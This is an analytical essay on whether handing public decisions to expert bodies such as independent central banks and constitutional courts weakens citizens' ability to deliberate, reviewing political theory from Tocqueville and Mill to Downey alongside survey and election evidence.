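# Does delegating public decisions to expert bodies erode citizens' deliberative capacity?

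## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Democracies leave many public decisions to unelected officials. Central banks set interest rates, regulators license medicines, hired managers run many American cities, and constitutional courts strike down statutes. Since the nineteenth century, political theorists have disagreed about how this affects citizens. Some hold that citizens who never have to weigh public questions slowly lose the ability to do so. Others doubt that most citizens ever had much of that ability, or think that people with fewer questions to consider would give more attention to those that remain.

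In the United States, for example, a committee of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, sets a target for the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. A higher rate makes mortgages and business loans more expensive, which slows spending and hiring and, after a delay, inflation. Savers gain, borrowers lose, and some people lose jobs they would otherwise have kept. If Congress set the rate, candidates would have to defend their choice to reporters, and a voter with a mortgage would have some reason to learn how interest rates work. With the committee in charge, the same voter can ignore the subject for a lifetime, and the committee will quite possibly choose a better rate than Congress would have. The voter may have lost nothing, or may have lost the habit of asking who is harmed by keeping inflation low, and with it the means of telling whether the committee does its job.

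Letting the committee set the interest rate is a case of delegation, which means giving a body that voters do not directly control the authority to make, or largely settle, a class of public decisions. The Federal Reserve is an expert body, meaning a public body whose members governments appoint for their knowledge and shield from day-to-day political instruction. Delegation comes in degrees. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's goals into law and could rewrite them, so voters have indirect influence over those goals, though not over next month's rate.

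### What counts as deliberative capacity

Deliberative capacity is the knowledge, reasoning skill, motivation and opportunities that citizens need to weigh public questions together and judge the people who decide them. A citizen can easily have some of these without the others. For example, a retired economist may understand monetary policy well but never have an opportunity to argue about it with anyone who disagrees, while a juror has the opportunity to deliberate but may know no law.

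Survey quizzes can measure knowledge, such as whether respondents know that central banks raise interest rates to bring inflation down. Skill is harder to measure because it involves doing something, such as noticing that a politician who blames the central bank for high prices has left out the cost of oil, or taking in an argument from someone with opposing interests. Motivation is the willingness to make that effort. Turnout is at best a rough sign of motivation, since people also vote out of habit.

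Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, divide deliberative capacity more finely, into self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They call these muscles because, in their account, each improves with training and weakens without use. The idea that they weaken without use is essentially the erosion claim. The paper assumes this more than it proves it, since it lists measuring how different designs of citizens' assembly affect the muscles as future work.

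Citizens' deliberative capacity is distinct from their trust in an expert body, the body's legitimacy and the quality of its decisions. A central bank can meet its inflation target, act within the law and enjoy wide public confidence while public understanding of its work shrinks to almost nothing. It can also make a serious mistake from which people learn a great deal. Evidence that citizens trust a regulator, or that the regulator performs well, is therefore not enough to establish whether delegation erodes their capacity.

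### Where the claim comes from

Alexis de Tocqueville gave the classic statement of the idea that deciding things makes people better at deciding them. In *Trial by Jury in the United States Considered as a Political Institution* (1835), he called the jury a "gratuitous public school ever open". He wrote that jurors learned the law because the lawyers explained it, the judge advised them, and even the passions of the parties helped them understand it. He thought civil juries served this purpose better than criminal ones, since few people expect to be prosecuted but anyone can be sued. He said he did not know whether juries helped the litigants, but he was certain that they benefited the jurors.

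Judges guided the jurors in this school, though, and Tocqueville thought this role gave American judges so much standing that no other country's judges were as powerful. (His contemporary Francis Lieber thought jurors were more ambivalent toward the professionals and more competent in their own right.) So Tocqueville admired citizens deciding alongside an expert rather than alone. His evidence is also thin. He attributed Americans' political good sense mainly to their long use of civil juries, but Americans also had town meetings and many newspapers, and he didn't compare jurors with similar people who had never served. Researchers have since made that comparison, using jurors' voting records.

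In 1840, Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that the despotism democracies had to fear was a mild, orderly, elected government that looks after people and spares them "all the care of thinking". He argued that electing such a government every few years would not help, because people who had given up managing their own small affairs would gradually lose the ability to think for themselves and would then vote badly.

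The passage needs care when applied to a single delegated decision, such as setting an interest rate. Tocqueville imagined a power that manages nearly everything, and he feared its daily rules in minor matters more than a few great commands. One delegated decision is not such a power, though a hundred might begin to resemble it. He also had no general objection to bodies outside the voters' control. He did say that the worst version would place all the powers of government in the hands of an unaccountable person or body, but in the next chapter he praised the courts as the greatest security for personal independence, partly because a court waits for somebody to bring it a complaint.

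John Stuart Mill supplied a mechanism in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that even under an all-seeing despot who made good laws, appointed the best people and kept taxes light, most subjects' minds would decline, because hardly anyone takes the trouble to think when the thinking will have "no outward effect". A few scholars and officials would stay mentally sharp, but everyone else would know public affairs only as people know a craft whose tools they have never used.

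A few paragraphs later Mill made an exception that covers most modern expert bodies. If the despot allowed a free press, open discussion and local self-government, he wrote, citizens' capacity for public affairs could still grow. Citizens of a democracy with an independent central bank have all of these, as well as an elected legislature. Later in the book he proposed an expert commission to draft the laws, leaving Parliament to pass them, reject them or send them back. His argument predicts severe decay where a ruler decides everything, but it doesn't establish how much decay follows when a committee decides one thing.

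The American jurist James Bradley Thayer applied this worry to courts that can strike down laws. Moyn and Stern (2025), in *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, trace his campaign to 1883, when he returned from watching Britain prepare to widen the vote and saw the US Supreme Court invalidate the Civil Rights Act of 1875. In Thayer's theory, which they call "educative democracy", a mass electorate will make mistakes but will learn from them better than any elite governing in its place, and a court that corrects those mistakes prevents that learning. Law & Liberty's *Judicial Review as Moral Hazard for Legislators and Citizens* compares the effect to car insurance. Drivers with cover may take less care, and legislators who expect judges to catch an unconstitutional law have less reason to check for themselves. Thayer thought that the public and its representatives both "lose much of what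 is best in the political experience of any nation".

Thayer pointed out in *John Marshall* (1901) that officials in every branch of government swear to uphold the constitution, and that some constitutional questions never reach a court. A president may have to decide whether to enforce a statute he believes is void, and the House of Representatives may have to decide whether to fund a treaty it believes is void. A legislature that has left all such thinking to judges will be out of practice when these questions arise.

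Thayer's remedy was for judges to uphold a law unless it was unconstitutional beyond rational question. Moyn and Stern think this remedy failed, because the Supreme Court officially adopted deference as its default in 1937 and, in their view, judges still have not restrained themselves. Thayer's diagnosis could still be right. But Law & Liberty, though sympathetic to the diagnosis, acknowledges that it rests on many empirical claims. The only evidence Law & Liberty offers is an anecdote that nearly all students answer "courts" when asked who mainly protects their rights.

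A century after Thayer's main article, the law professor Mark Tushnet gave the worry its present name in *Policy Distortion and Democratic Debilitation* (1995), which distinguishes two kinds of damage. Policy distortion occurs when legislators heed the judges too much and pick less effective laws because those are easier to defend in court. Democratic debilitation is the weakening of public and legislative judgment when people rely on another body to decide. Legislators and voters stop taking their own views of the constitution seriously, and Tushnet quotes Thayer on the reasoning: "if we are wrong, they say, the courts will correct it." Both kinds can occur at once. With a central bank, policy distortion would be a finance minister trimming a sensible budget to please the bank, and democratic debilitation would be a parliament passing any budget at all because it expects the bank to deal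 with the inflation.

Canada had meanwhile adopted a possible remedy in section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms. This section, the notwithstanding clause, lets a legislature put a statute into effect despite certain Charter rights, for renewable terms of five years. Some American scholars hoped that courts could then review laws strictly while legislatures kept the last word and continued to think about rights for themselves. Tushnet concluded that the clause had failed. Legislatures rarely used it. Quebec had discredited it early on by applying it to all of its legislation, and the wording also discouraged its use, because a legislature that invoked it seemed to admit violating rights when it might only disagree with the judges about what those rights required. Tushnet (2003), in *New Forms of Judicial Review*, added that a government may hold back simply because forcing its members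 to vote for an override would lose it support on other bills. He also withdrew his earlier suggestion that legislatures should have been able to use the clause only after a court had ruled.

Rare use of an override is not clear evidence of debilitation. It could mean that the legislature has stopped thinking, but it could equally mean that the legislature agrees with the judges or cannot risk a fight with them. One case that Tushnet discusses even suggests the opposite of debilitation. In 1995 the Canadian Supreme Court, by five votes to four, gave a man on trial for rape broad rights to see the complainants' counselling records. Parliament responded with a law that followed the dissenting judges, and the court accepted it.

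The clause has also come back into use. In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec had validly used its override power to shield its secularism law, known as Bill 21. As CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reported, the ruling accepts pre-emptive use, so a legislature need not wait for a court to find a violation. Several of the judges also held that a court may still declare such a law inconsistent with the Charter, which would at least make the disagreement public. This evidence concerns courts and legislatures and does not measure what Canadian voters knew or how well they reasoned.

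### How much was there to lose

Voters may never have been able to judge an interest rate. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that modern public affairs lie too far outside ordinary experience for most people to judge them on the merits, and that people act on simplified pictures of a world they never see. He expected the public, at most, to step in occasionally during a crisis and back one set of insiders against another. The economist Joseph Schumpeter was harsher in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), where he wrote that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. He reduced democracy to a competition among leaders for votes.

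Schumpeter's explanation is close to Mill's. People think hard when their choices have consequences they can feel, and a single vote has almost none. But Mill believed that a share in government could lift people out of their passivity, while Schumpeter found them passive even though they could vote. If Schumpeter is right, delegation cannot erode citizens' deliberative capacity much, and citizens who are ignorant under an independent central bank would have been ignorant without one.

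The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and expects politics to do harm. *Against Democracy* (2016) sorts citizens into "hobbits", who know and care little, "hooligans", who follow politics the way fans follow a team, and "vulcans", who weigh evidence coolly. Brennan thinks political engagement mostly turns hobbits into hooligans. On that view, taking interest rates out of party politics might improve how people think about them. The complaint is most plausible for campaigns and partisan argument. Brennan extends it to organised deliberation, where its plausibility depends on the evidence from juries and assemblies.

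A more moderate position, a version of which the political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended, is that citizens should choose the aims and experts the means, so that nobody has to master monetary economics in order to vote. Britain's arrangement is much like this, with an elected government setting the inflation target and the Bank of England setting the interest rate. But choosing the means also involves choices about aims. Bringing inflation down in one year instead of three may put more people out of work, and no economic model can settle whether the speed is worth it. The division of labour reduces what citizens have to know, perhaps by a lot, but they still have to judge such trade-offs and notice when the experts are pursuing something other than the agreed aim.

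### Routes to erosion and to improvement

Delegation could weaken capacity by four routes. The incentive to learn falls when votes no longer settle the matter, as Mill argued. People get less practice, which is Tocqueville's jury in reverse. Responsibility blurs: when prices jump, the minister points to the bank, the bank points to its legal mandate, and a voter who wants to punish somebody cannot tell whom. And the public agenda gets shorter, because parties have little reason to campaign on what they cannot deliver, and news desks little reason to cover a fight that nobody is having. (The political theorist Leah Downey makes a parallel argument about legislatures, which can also forget how to do what they have handed over.)

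Delegation could also help citizens deliberate, in three ways. Attention is scarce, and a voter who need not think about interest rates can give more time to other issues, such as the local school. Expert bodies produce information that politicians might not, such as inspection reports or forecasts without a minister's spin. Many must also publish their reasons, which gives critics specific arguments to challenge that they would not have if party leaders had settled the matter in private. These benefits are not automatic, because voters may not use the freed time on public issues, and minutes written for bond traders do little to inform other citizens.

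Several of these effects can occur together and hide one another. If campaigns stop discussing monetary policy while a few thousand keen readers learn a great deal from the bank's reports, average knowledge may barely change even though the gap between those readers and everyone else has grown.

### What an informed vote is worth

The incentive route is the easiest to put into numbers. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave the standard formula for the decision to vote in 1968, and with one more term it covers the decision to become informed:

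gain = *p* × *s* × *B* + *D* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome, and *B* is how much better off that person would be if the better option won. *D* is whatever the person gets from a sense of duty or interest in the subject, and *C* is what the person gives up to learn about it. The added term, *s*, is the share of the outcome that the vote still controls. It is 1 if elected politicians decide everything and one half if they have delegated half of what matters.

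We can compare a voter among 100,000 with a member of a 100-person citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lottery who hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. We assume the assembly decides by vote. If every split of the other votes is equally likely and a coin toss breaks ties, the voter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive and the member has a 1 in 100 chance. We also assume that each has a personal stake of $10,000 and needs three hours to learn about the issue, with time valued at $20 an hour. For now, we set duty and interest at zero.

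| | *p* × *s* × *B* with full control | with half control | Gain after $60 of effort, full control | half control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter among 100,000 | $0.10 | $0.05 | −$59.90 | −$59.95 |
| Member of a 100-person assembly | $100 | $50 | +$40 | −$10 |

Delegating half of the outcome lowers a voter's gain from studying by five cents, but that gain was already smaller than the cost. People who study anyway do so because duty or interest is worth about $60 to them, and delegation changes the decision only for someone whose *D* lies between $59.90 and $59.95. For an assembly member, the same change turns studying from a gain into a loss, so *s* matters for assemblies. Most assemblies only recommend, and their *s* depends on how likely the government is to act on what they say. Residents outside the assembly get none of this incentive to study, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects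 that such a body expects them to defer blindly to its members.

These calculations overstate the value of study because they assume that an informed person votes for the better option and an uninformed one does not. But they may understate voters' concern for others. A voter who values the better outcome at $100 for each of the 100,000 residents has a stake of $10 million. An informed vote is then worth $100, the same as for the assembly member, and halving *s* reduces that by $50. The five-cent result holds only for people who consider mainly their own gain.

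Delegation could also change *D* and *C*, and this could do real damage. Suppose television debates, party leaflets and arguments at work cut the cost of understanding monetary policy from $60 to $15. If the parties drop the subject once the central bank takes over, the cost goes back up by $45, which is 900 times the loss through *s*. Interest can fade in the same way, because people tend to follow what those around them are arguing about. For voters who count mainly their own gain, then, a large effect would have to come through parties, media and habit. It would probably take years to appear, so a survey a few months after a reform could easily miss it.

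### What a good test needs

Testing the claim requires comparing citizens who live under an expert body with citizens who do not, because both groups may know little about the body's subject and only the difference between them bears on the claim. Even that difference can mislead, since governments do not delegate at random. A country may let a central bank set interest rates because its public debate about them had already broken down. The better designs follow the same places before and after a change and compare them with similar places that did not change. Studies of juries and assemblies face the related problem of self-selection whenever people who agree to take part already differ from those who decline.

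A test of the claim has to measure deliberative capacity itself. Turnout and trust are easy to collect but measure other things, as does a person's own report of understanding politics well. A test of factual knowledge gets closer. Researchers could get closer still by giving people an unfamiliar policy dispute with conflicting evidence and scoring how they handle it.

David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes tools that build a skill in their users from tools that replace it. Practised abacus users can often calculate without one by picturing the beads. A pocket calculator replaces the skill, so without it the owner is no better at long division than before, and may be worse. Chwalisz and colleagues apply the distinction to deliberation and ask whether a technology leaves participants more capable at the end than at the start. The distinction suggests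 a sharper test, the removal test, which checks whether people can still do a task once the tool or body that did it for them is gone. Political events sometimes create the conditions for this test unplanned, as when a city abolishes the post of manager or a referendum puts to everyone a question that officials used to settle. Researchers should measure people's ability straight away and again some months later, since a skill that has only gone rusty comes back with use.

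The analogy with tools is weak because someone who relies on a calculator could usually do some arithmetic beforehand, whereas hardly any citizen has ever set an interest rate. If delegation erodes deliberative capacity, much of the loss may fall on people who grow up after the decision has been delegated and never learn what their grandparents learned from hearing politicians argue about it. A removal test on the present generation would not detect this loss unless it compared them with people of the same age in places where politicians kept arguing about the decision.

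## Independent central banks

Central bank independence means that the law protects a central bank's decisions, staff and budget from government instruction. Most countries now have some form of it, and van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, reports that at least 78 national constitutions mention the central bank's status. Independence is a good first case because central banks' decisions matter to nearly everyone, the transfer of power can usually be dated, and economists have studied the results for more than thirty years. Most of their work concerns inflation, with much less on citizens.

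### Why governments gave up the interest rate

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government which always does what looks best at the moment can end up worse off than one that commits to a policy in advance. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied this to inflation in 1983. Suppose a government promises stable prices, and workers and firms agree wages for the year on that basis. Unexpected inflation would then make labour cheaper in real terms, so firms would hire and unemployment would fall for a while. A government facing an election will be tempted to create that inflation. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the government's best plan changes once people have acted on its promise.

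A hypothetical example shows how far the temptation goes. Suppose unemployment is two percentage points above its ideal level, ideal inflation is zero, and each point of inflation beyond what people expected cuts unemployment by one point. The policymaker gives unemployment and inflation equal weight, and the harm from each grows with the square of its distance from the ideal. If everyone expects zero inflation, the policymaker does best by creating 1%, which leaves both unemployment and inflation one point too high. If everyone expects 1%, the best choice is 1.5%, and if they expect 1.5%, it is 1.75%. Expected and actual inflation match only at 2%, where unemployment is again two points above its ideal level.

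In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this by handing the decision to a "conservative" central banker who minds inflation more than the public does. If the banker gives inflation four times the weight, the same calculation gives inflation of 0.5% instead of 2%. But when a shock threatens to add a percentage point to unemployment, the conservative banker offsets only a fifth of it by letting prices rise, while the original policymaker would offset half. Whoever picks the banker is therefore also choosing how much unemployment the country will accept to keep prices stable, and voters could reasonably have opinions about that choice.

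The prediction about inflation has held up fairly well. *Central bank independence* (Nagel 2026) gives a fair account of the doubts, although Joachim Nagel heads Germany's central bank and so is hardly neutral. A 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that among sixteen rich countries, those with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation and no worse growth. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference, but low turnover of governors did. Later studies designed to better separate cause from coincidence mostly find a smaller effect.

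The economist Adam Posen gave the main reason for caution in the 1990s, when he argued that a country that dislikes inflation may choose both an independent bank and low inflation, without the first causing the second. Any comparison of voters has the same problem, since people who want an independent bank may also vote differently for other reasons. Nagel adds that independence works only where politicians, markets and the public broadly want stable prices. If he is right, central bankers have their own reason to care whether citizens understand their work.

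### What voters punish

Economic voting means rewarding or punishing a government at the polls for the state of the economy. It provides one of the few records of how citizens judge policy. If delegation changes how citizens judge their governments, the economy may affect votes less in countries with more independent central banks. Researchers could test this with the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which has surveyed voters in many countries after national elections since 1996, using a common set of questions.

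Such a pattern would be hard to interpret. A central bank's legal position seldom changes much between elections, so the test would mostly compare different countries. Countries with strong central banks might also have more coalition governments, for instance, and a coalition makes it hard to know whom to blame for a recession.

Even if independence were the cause, voters might have become either better or worse judges. A voter who knows that the central bank sets interest rates, and so stops blaming the finance minister for the cost of a mortgage, has judged better than before, while one who gives up because they cannot work out who is responsible has judged worse. Both will put less weight on the economy when they vote, so researchers cannot distinguish them using an election survey that records only votes and views of the economy.

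There is some reason to suspect that independent central banks leave citizens confused about who is responsible for the economy. Milton Friedman read the Federal Reserve's annual reports from 1913 onwards and noticed that the Fed described monetary policy as a powerful instrument in skilful hands in good years, and as one limited tool among many in bad years. Van 't Klooster sees the same pattern after the 2008 financial crisis. Central bankers explained that they had to buy bonds on a huge scale because governments would not spend, and politicians then blamed the central banks for the side effects. He concludes that citizens have "zoned out" of the subject. That may well be true, but he gives no survey evidence, and he also thinks that money would be an obscure topic even without independent central banks.

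A third possibility is that voters judge governments accurately but still become more forgiving. *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (Dziuda and Pflueger 2026) adds an election to the theory of Barro, Gordon and Rogoff. Governments differ in competence, and an incompetent one adopts policies, such as tariffs or clumsy regulation, that raise both prices and unemployment. Voters know the unemployment rate and how strict the central bank is, and from these they infer how competent their government is. They then choose between that government and a challenger who might be better or much worse.

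Because voters dislike risk, they will keep a government that is somewhat below average. The model gives the largest shortfall they will tolerate, measured in points of unemployment:

largest tolerated shortfall = √(*d*² + (*w* / (1 + *w*))² × *σ*²) − *d*

Here *d* is how far unemployment normally stands above its ideal level, *w* is the weight the central bank gives to inflation, and *σ* is how widely governments differ in competence. If *d* is 2, as in the example above, and *σ* is also 2, voters with an even-handed bank (*w* = 1) keep a government that raises unemployment by as much as 0.24 of a point. This limit rises to 0.56 with a strict bank (*w* = 4). Voters tolerate more because a strict bank holds down the inflation they would otherwise expect under a poor government. It would also do less to cushion job losses if the challenger proved disastrous, which makes changing governments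 riskier.

The voters in this model understand more economics than any real electorate, yet they still become more lenient toward governments under a strict central bank. Evidence that governments survive more easily under such a bank therefore doesn't show that voters have lost their judgment. But in the model, this leniency keeps mediocre governments in office and raises average unemployment.

In the model, voters also need to know the bank's aims to interpret the unemployment figures. An even-handed bank absorbs half of the damage a bad government does in its first term, so a one-point rise in unemployment implies that bad policy would have caused a two-point rise without the bank. A strict bank absorbs only a fifth, so the same rise implies 1.25 points. A voter who follows the unemployment rate closely but doesn't know the bank's aims will misjudge the government in one case or the other.

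Dziuda and Pflueger compared the model with 91 elections in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998. An overall index of independence had no clear relationship with leaders' re-election. When they split the index up, a one standard deviation increase in the priority that the bank's legal mandate gave to price stability was associated with a 7.5 percentage point higher chance of re-election. Leaders tended to do worse where somebody other than the government appointed the governor, although that result was less consistent. Studies that rely on a single score can hide these opposing relationships.

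The economists then studied the arrival of the euro in 1999, which gave its members a common central bank with a strict mandate. Leaders' chances of re-election rose more in countries where the mandate had tightened more. But the euro came with many other reforms, and the economists decline to call their results causal. The earlier comparison covers 91 elections but gives each country only one independence score, dating from the 1970s, so it has only about 20 separate measurements of independence. The score for the mandate alone accounts for about 2% of the variation in who won.

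Re-election rates are also an imperfect measure of economic voting, because leaders can win more often even if voters give the economy as much weight as before. Researchers could learn more by asking voters who sets interest rates and checking whether those who know are the ones who have stopped blaming the government. If so, weaker economic voting looks like the result of voters correctly understanding who is responsible. If it is just as common among people who don't know, it looks more like confusion, or like voters following parties that have stopped arguing about interest rates.

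### What people know about the central bank

Britain ought to provide the best evidence, because the handover there was sudden. In May 1997 the government gave the Bank of England responsibility for setting interest rates, and its Monetary Policy Committee has set them ever since (Bank of England, *Public attitudes to inflation and interest rates*, 2007). The Bank later started a regular survey that asks people, among other things, who sets interest rates and how rates relate to inflation. In an early round, four times as many people said they would prefer a rise in interest rates as said they would prefer a rise in prices. A large part of the public evidently had a view on the aim of the policy, regardless of how much they knew about the means.

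The public's knowledge of the Bank of England was patchy. ForexLive's *There's more to the BOE survey than they let on*, a 2015 trade press article, reported survey results that the Bank had not emphasised. Only 5% of respondents could name the Monetary Policy Committee as the body that sets interest rates. Another 34% named the Bank of England, which is close enough for most purposes, and 51% did not know. On a related question, 62% said that the Bank sets rates and 13% said that government ministers do. According to the article, the results had barely changed over the years.

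Flat results under independence are some evidence against a slow and continuing decline. They cannot show whether people knew more when the Chancellor of the Exchequer set interest rates and newspapers treated each decision as politics, because the survey began only after the Bank became independent. No study seems to have used the same questions to measure what the British public knew about interest rates before and after May 1997. Such a study could have compared generations, since anyone now under about 47 was too young to vote in a British general election while the Chancellor still set the rate.

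The record of media debate has the same gap. Koop and Scotto di Vettimo (2023), in *Do the media scrutinise central banking?*, collected news articles about the Bank of England published between 1997 and 2020. They found that evaluative and negative coverage varied with the results of the Bank's policy, though only in part of their data. *Non-majoritarian institutions, media coverage, and 'reinforced accountability'*, a related study of similar articles, found more coverage around major decisions and linked coverage to both parliamentary oversight and the Bank's own efforts to explain itself. So British journalists kept writing about monetary policy after politicians gave up control of it. But because the articles start in 1997, they can't show whether journalists wrote more or less than before, or wrote better.

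One comparison does point towards erosion, though it has another possible explanation. *It's Time to Learn About Monetary Policy Again*, from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, reports that people know a lot about tax and government spending but remarkably little about the purpose of monetary policy. They understand that a higher interest rate will raise their mortgage payments, but they do not connect interest rates with inflation. This could be because people learn about what politicians argue over, and elected politicians still fight over tax and spending but no longer control interest rates. It could also be because tax is easier to understand. A tax rise appears on a payslip, while a rise in interest rates slows inflation through a long chain of effects on borrowing, hiring and pricing that economists still dispute.

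Americans' opinions about central bank independence depend heavily on what they imagine would replace it. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, surveyed about 1,500 people through an online panel in August 2024, during the presidential campaign. Everyone read a short explanation of what the Federal Reserve does and how the law protects it, then said whether its independence should increase or decrease. Nearly half wanted no change, about 30% wanted less independence and fewer than 20% wanted more. Some respondents then read that a weaker Federal Reserve would probably mean more power for the president, and everyone answered the question again.

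Support for independence rose by 24% of a standard deviation among people who received only that information. This is a modest shift but a sensible one, since who takes over is an obvious thing to ask about before abolishing anything. Other respondents also read that Donald Trump or Kamala Harris was likely to win. Among people who identified with a party, support rose by 44% of a standard deviation if they had read that the other side was ahead, and by only 15% if they had read that their own side was. (The comparison that the researchers had registered in advance was less dramatic. Measured against people who had read only about the president's powers, news of a win for one's own party reduced support by 13% of a standard deviation, and news of a win for the other party had no statistically clear effect.)

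After the election, the researchers questioned 1,022 of the same people again. Democrats had become more favourable to the Federal Reserve's independence and Republicans less. Material interest doesn't seem to explain this, because supporters of the two parties gave similar answers about whether high or low interest rates would suit them personally. Knowing more about the Federal Reserve didn't predict support for its independence very well either. Many people seem to have been considering whom they wanted to keep from influencing interest rates, which is a real constitutional question but not a question about monetary policy.

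The experiment is a limited test of what people understand. It described only the president as a replacement, and people might have responded differently to giving Congress more say. Participants were also told, before answering any questions, that higher rates are usually necessary to bring inflation down. The results show that ordinary people can use a relevant fact about the institution when given one, but they cannot show that independence made Americans ignorant, because nobody in the sample lived under a politically run central bank.

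Central banks may be able to supply such facts themselves, and plain language helps when people read the material. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that began inside the government, worked with the Bank of England to test a "Relatable Summary", which ties the Bank's message to everyday life. Readers understood it better than the Bank's existing illustrated summary, and it did the most to improve their opinion of the Bank. Central banks can also convey uncertainty. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchors aweigh?* that members of the public could understand a fan chart, which shows a forecast as a band that widens into the future.

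Outside an experiment, few people read a central bank's summaries, so the message has to reach them through the press. In *Central bank communications that reach the public*, Tong and Cherry (2026) tried to trace that message through newspapers in Canada, Britain and the United States. They counted words that suggested tighter or looser policy in central bank statements and compared them with newspaper coverage from the three days before to measure the surprise in each statement. Between 30% and 60% of that surprise passed into later coverage. When a statement suggested policy tight enough to push share prices down by 1%, households lowered the inflation they expected over the next year by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly half of a typical monthly change. The effect was stronger when newspapers gave more space to inflation and monetary policy in Britain and the United States, but not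 in Canada.

This qualifies an earlier view that almost nothing central banks say reaches the public. But people can expect lower inflation without understanding it. A household can read in a headline that the Bank sounds tough, revise its guess about prices, and still be unable to say who loses from tough policy. Central banks want to shift expectations because that makes their policy work, but they have less reason to want a public that can argue with them.

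The way officials speak partly fits this suspicion. King's College London's *Central bank shifts tone when reputation is threatened, study finds* describes an analysis by Scotto di Vettimo and Koop of more than 900 speeches by members of the Monetary Policy Committee between 1997 and 2024. When press coverage turned against the Bank, members talked more about ordinary people. When the economic figures were bad, their language became more technical, which the researchers compare to staying silent. So citizens are least likely to hear a clear explanation when they most need one, after the Bank has missed its target.

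### What legislators stop imagining

Voters may lose touch with monetary policy partly because their representatives did so first. Leah Downey makes the fullest argument of this kind in her dissertation, *Democratizing Money* (2021), and her book *Our Money* (2024). She examines what happens over time to a legislature that delegates monetary policy and then leaves the arrangement alone. She does not claim that the Federal Reserve is unlawful or that democracies can do without experts.

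Her first premise is that elected officials in a democracy have to steer policy, and that authorising it once is not enough. Her second is that legislatures have handed monetary policy to central banks and govern them through rules set years ago. The second premise is hard to dispute. As van 't Klooster points out, the Federal Reserve Act names maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates as goals but doesn't rank them, and the Federal Reserve, not Congress, chose the 2% inflation target.

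Downey's argument depends on the claim that fixed guardrails alone gradually weaken the chain of power from the people through their representatives to the officials. New problems arise, the central bank finds ways to deal with them, and Congress gets used to not being consulted. Eventually, monetary policymakers shape what the legislature can do and even what it can imagine doing. Because the people exercise control through the legislature, they lose control as well. Downey's worry about monetary policy resembles Tushnet's worry about courts and rights.

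Hughes disputes this view of Congress in *Banking on Democracy*. Since 1980 Congress has, among other things, changed the rules on interest rate ceilings, redrawn the list of banks that the Federal Reserve regulates, required the Federal Reserve to run stress tests and enabled it to lend to medium-sized companies. Alan Greenspan, a former chair, gave politicians his views on everything from tax cuts to Medicare. The changes are good evidence that Congress still has power over the Federal Reserve, but weaker evidence that politicians still think imaginatively about monetary policy. Most of them concern banking rules and lending powers, and none altered the goals of monetary policy. Greenspan's advice does little to answer the worry that politicians no longer think about the central bank's work, because he was advising them on their own.

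No one has measured whether legislators' imagination has shrunk. One could read several decades of committee hearings and compare the number of questions that proposed a different goal or tool with the number that only asked the chair for a forecast. A fall in questions proposing alternatives would support the argument, though it could also mean that legislators had come to agree with the policy. Dominic Pino, a conservative critic of the book, accepts more of its argument than Hughes does. In *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?* (2025), he calls Downey "completely correct" that delegation has left Congress in a state of learned helplessness, but he would start reclaiming powers in almost any area other than monetary policy.

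Her remedy, which she calls iterative governance, requires a legislature to know its power over the officials it appoints and show it regularly. She proposes two reforms for the United States. Congress would re-charter the Federal Reserve and the rest of the monetary system at regular intervals, so that the arrangement would continue only if legislators renewed it. Congress would also issue credit guidance each year, much as it now passes annual spending bills, to steer where new lending goes. The guidance might, in Hughes's example, make mortgages cheaper and loans to private equity firms more expensive, or it might favour green technology or a border wall. The appeal for citizens is that the question would return on a known date and the parties would have to address it.

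The critics mostly object that monetary policy would get worse. Hughes thinks legislators have too many problems to manage the details of any of them, and asks whether Congress would also choose which antitrust cases to bring. Pino relies on Kydland and Prescott, and on the example of Richard Nixon, who pressed the chair of the Federal Reserve, Arthur Burns, to loosen policy before the 1972 election. Burns did so, and inflation followed. Pino adds that voters hate inflation more than almost anything except perhaps unemployment, so the people Downey speaks for may not want what she proposes.

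The time-inconsistency argument is a stronger objection to Downey's proposal for annual credit guidance than to her proposal for a renewable charter. A charter renewed every fifteen years, for example, would not let politicians surprise workers with inflation before an election, although confidence might weaken as the deadline approached. Annual credit guidance is riskier because it would be issued every election year, and a party could use it to make borrowing cheap for the voters it needed. Someone who accepts Downey's diagnosis but worries about inflation could support the charter reform without the credit guidance.

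Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, made the main case for the other side in *Unelected Power* (2018). In his view, a legislature may delegate to unelected officials if it gives them a clear goal and clear instruments and keeps for itself the big choices about who gains and who loses. Public argument takes place when the legislature writes the mandate, and officials then look for the best way to carry it out. If that worked, citizens would need to deliberate about the mandate but could safely ignore the monthly decisions.

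Van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, replies that mandates are seldom so clear. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to go above its target. It chose to let prices rise rather than raise interest rates, and its governor said that raising rates would have put 250,000 people out of work. The German central bank faced a similar choice after reunification in 1990, refused to let inflation rise, and caused a deep recession. No legislature had settled either question in advance. The bond purchases after 2008 also had large effects on the distribution of wealth. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that they raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by about £3,000 each on average and that of the richest tenth by £350,000.

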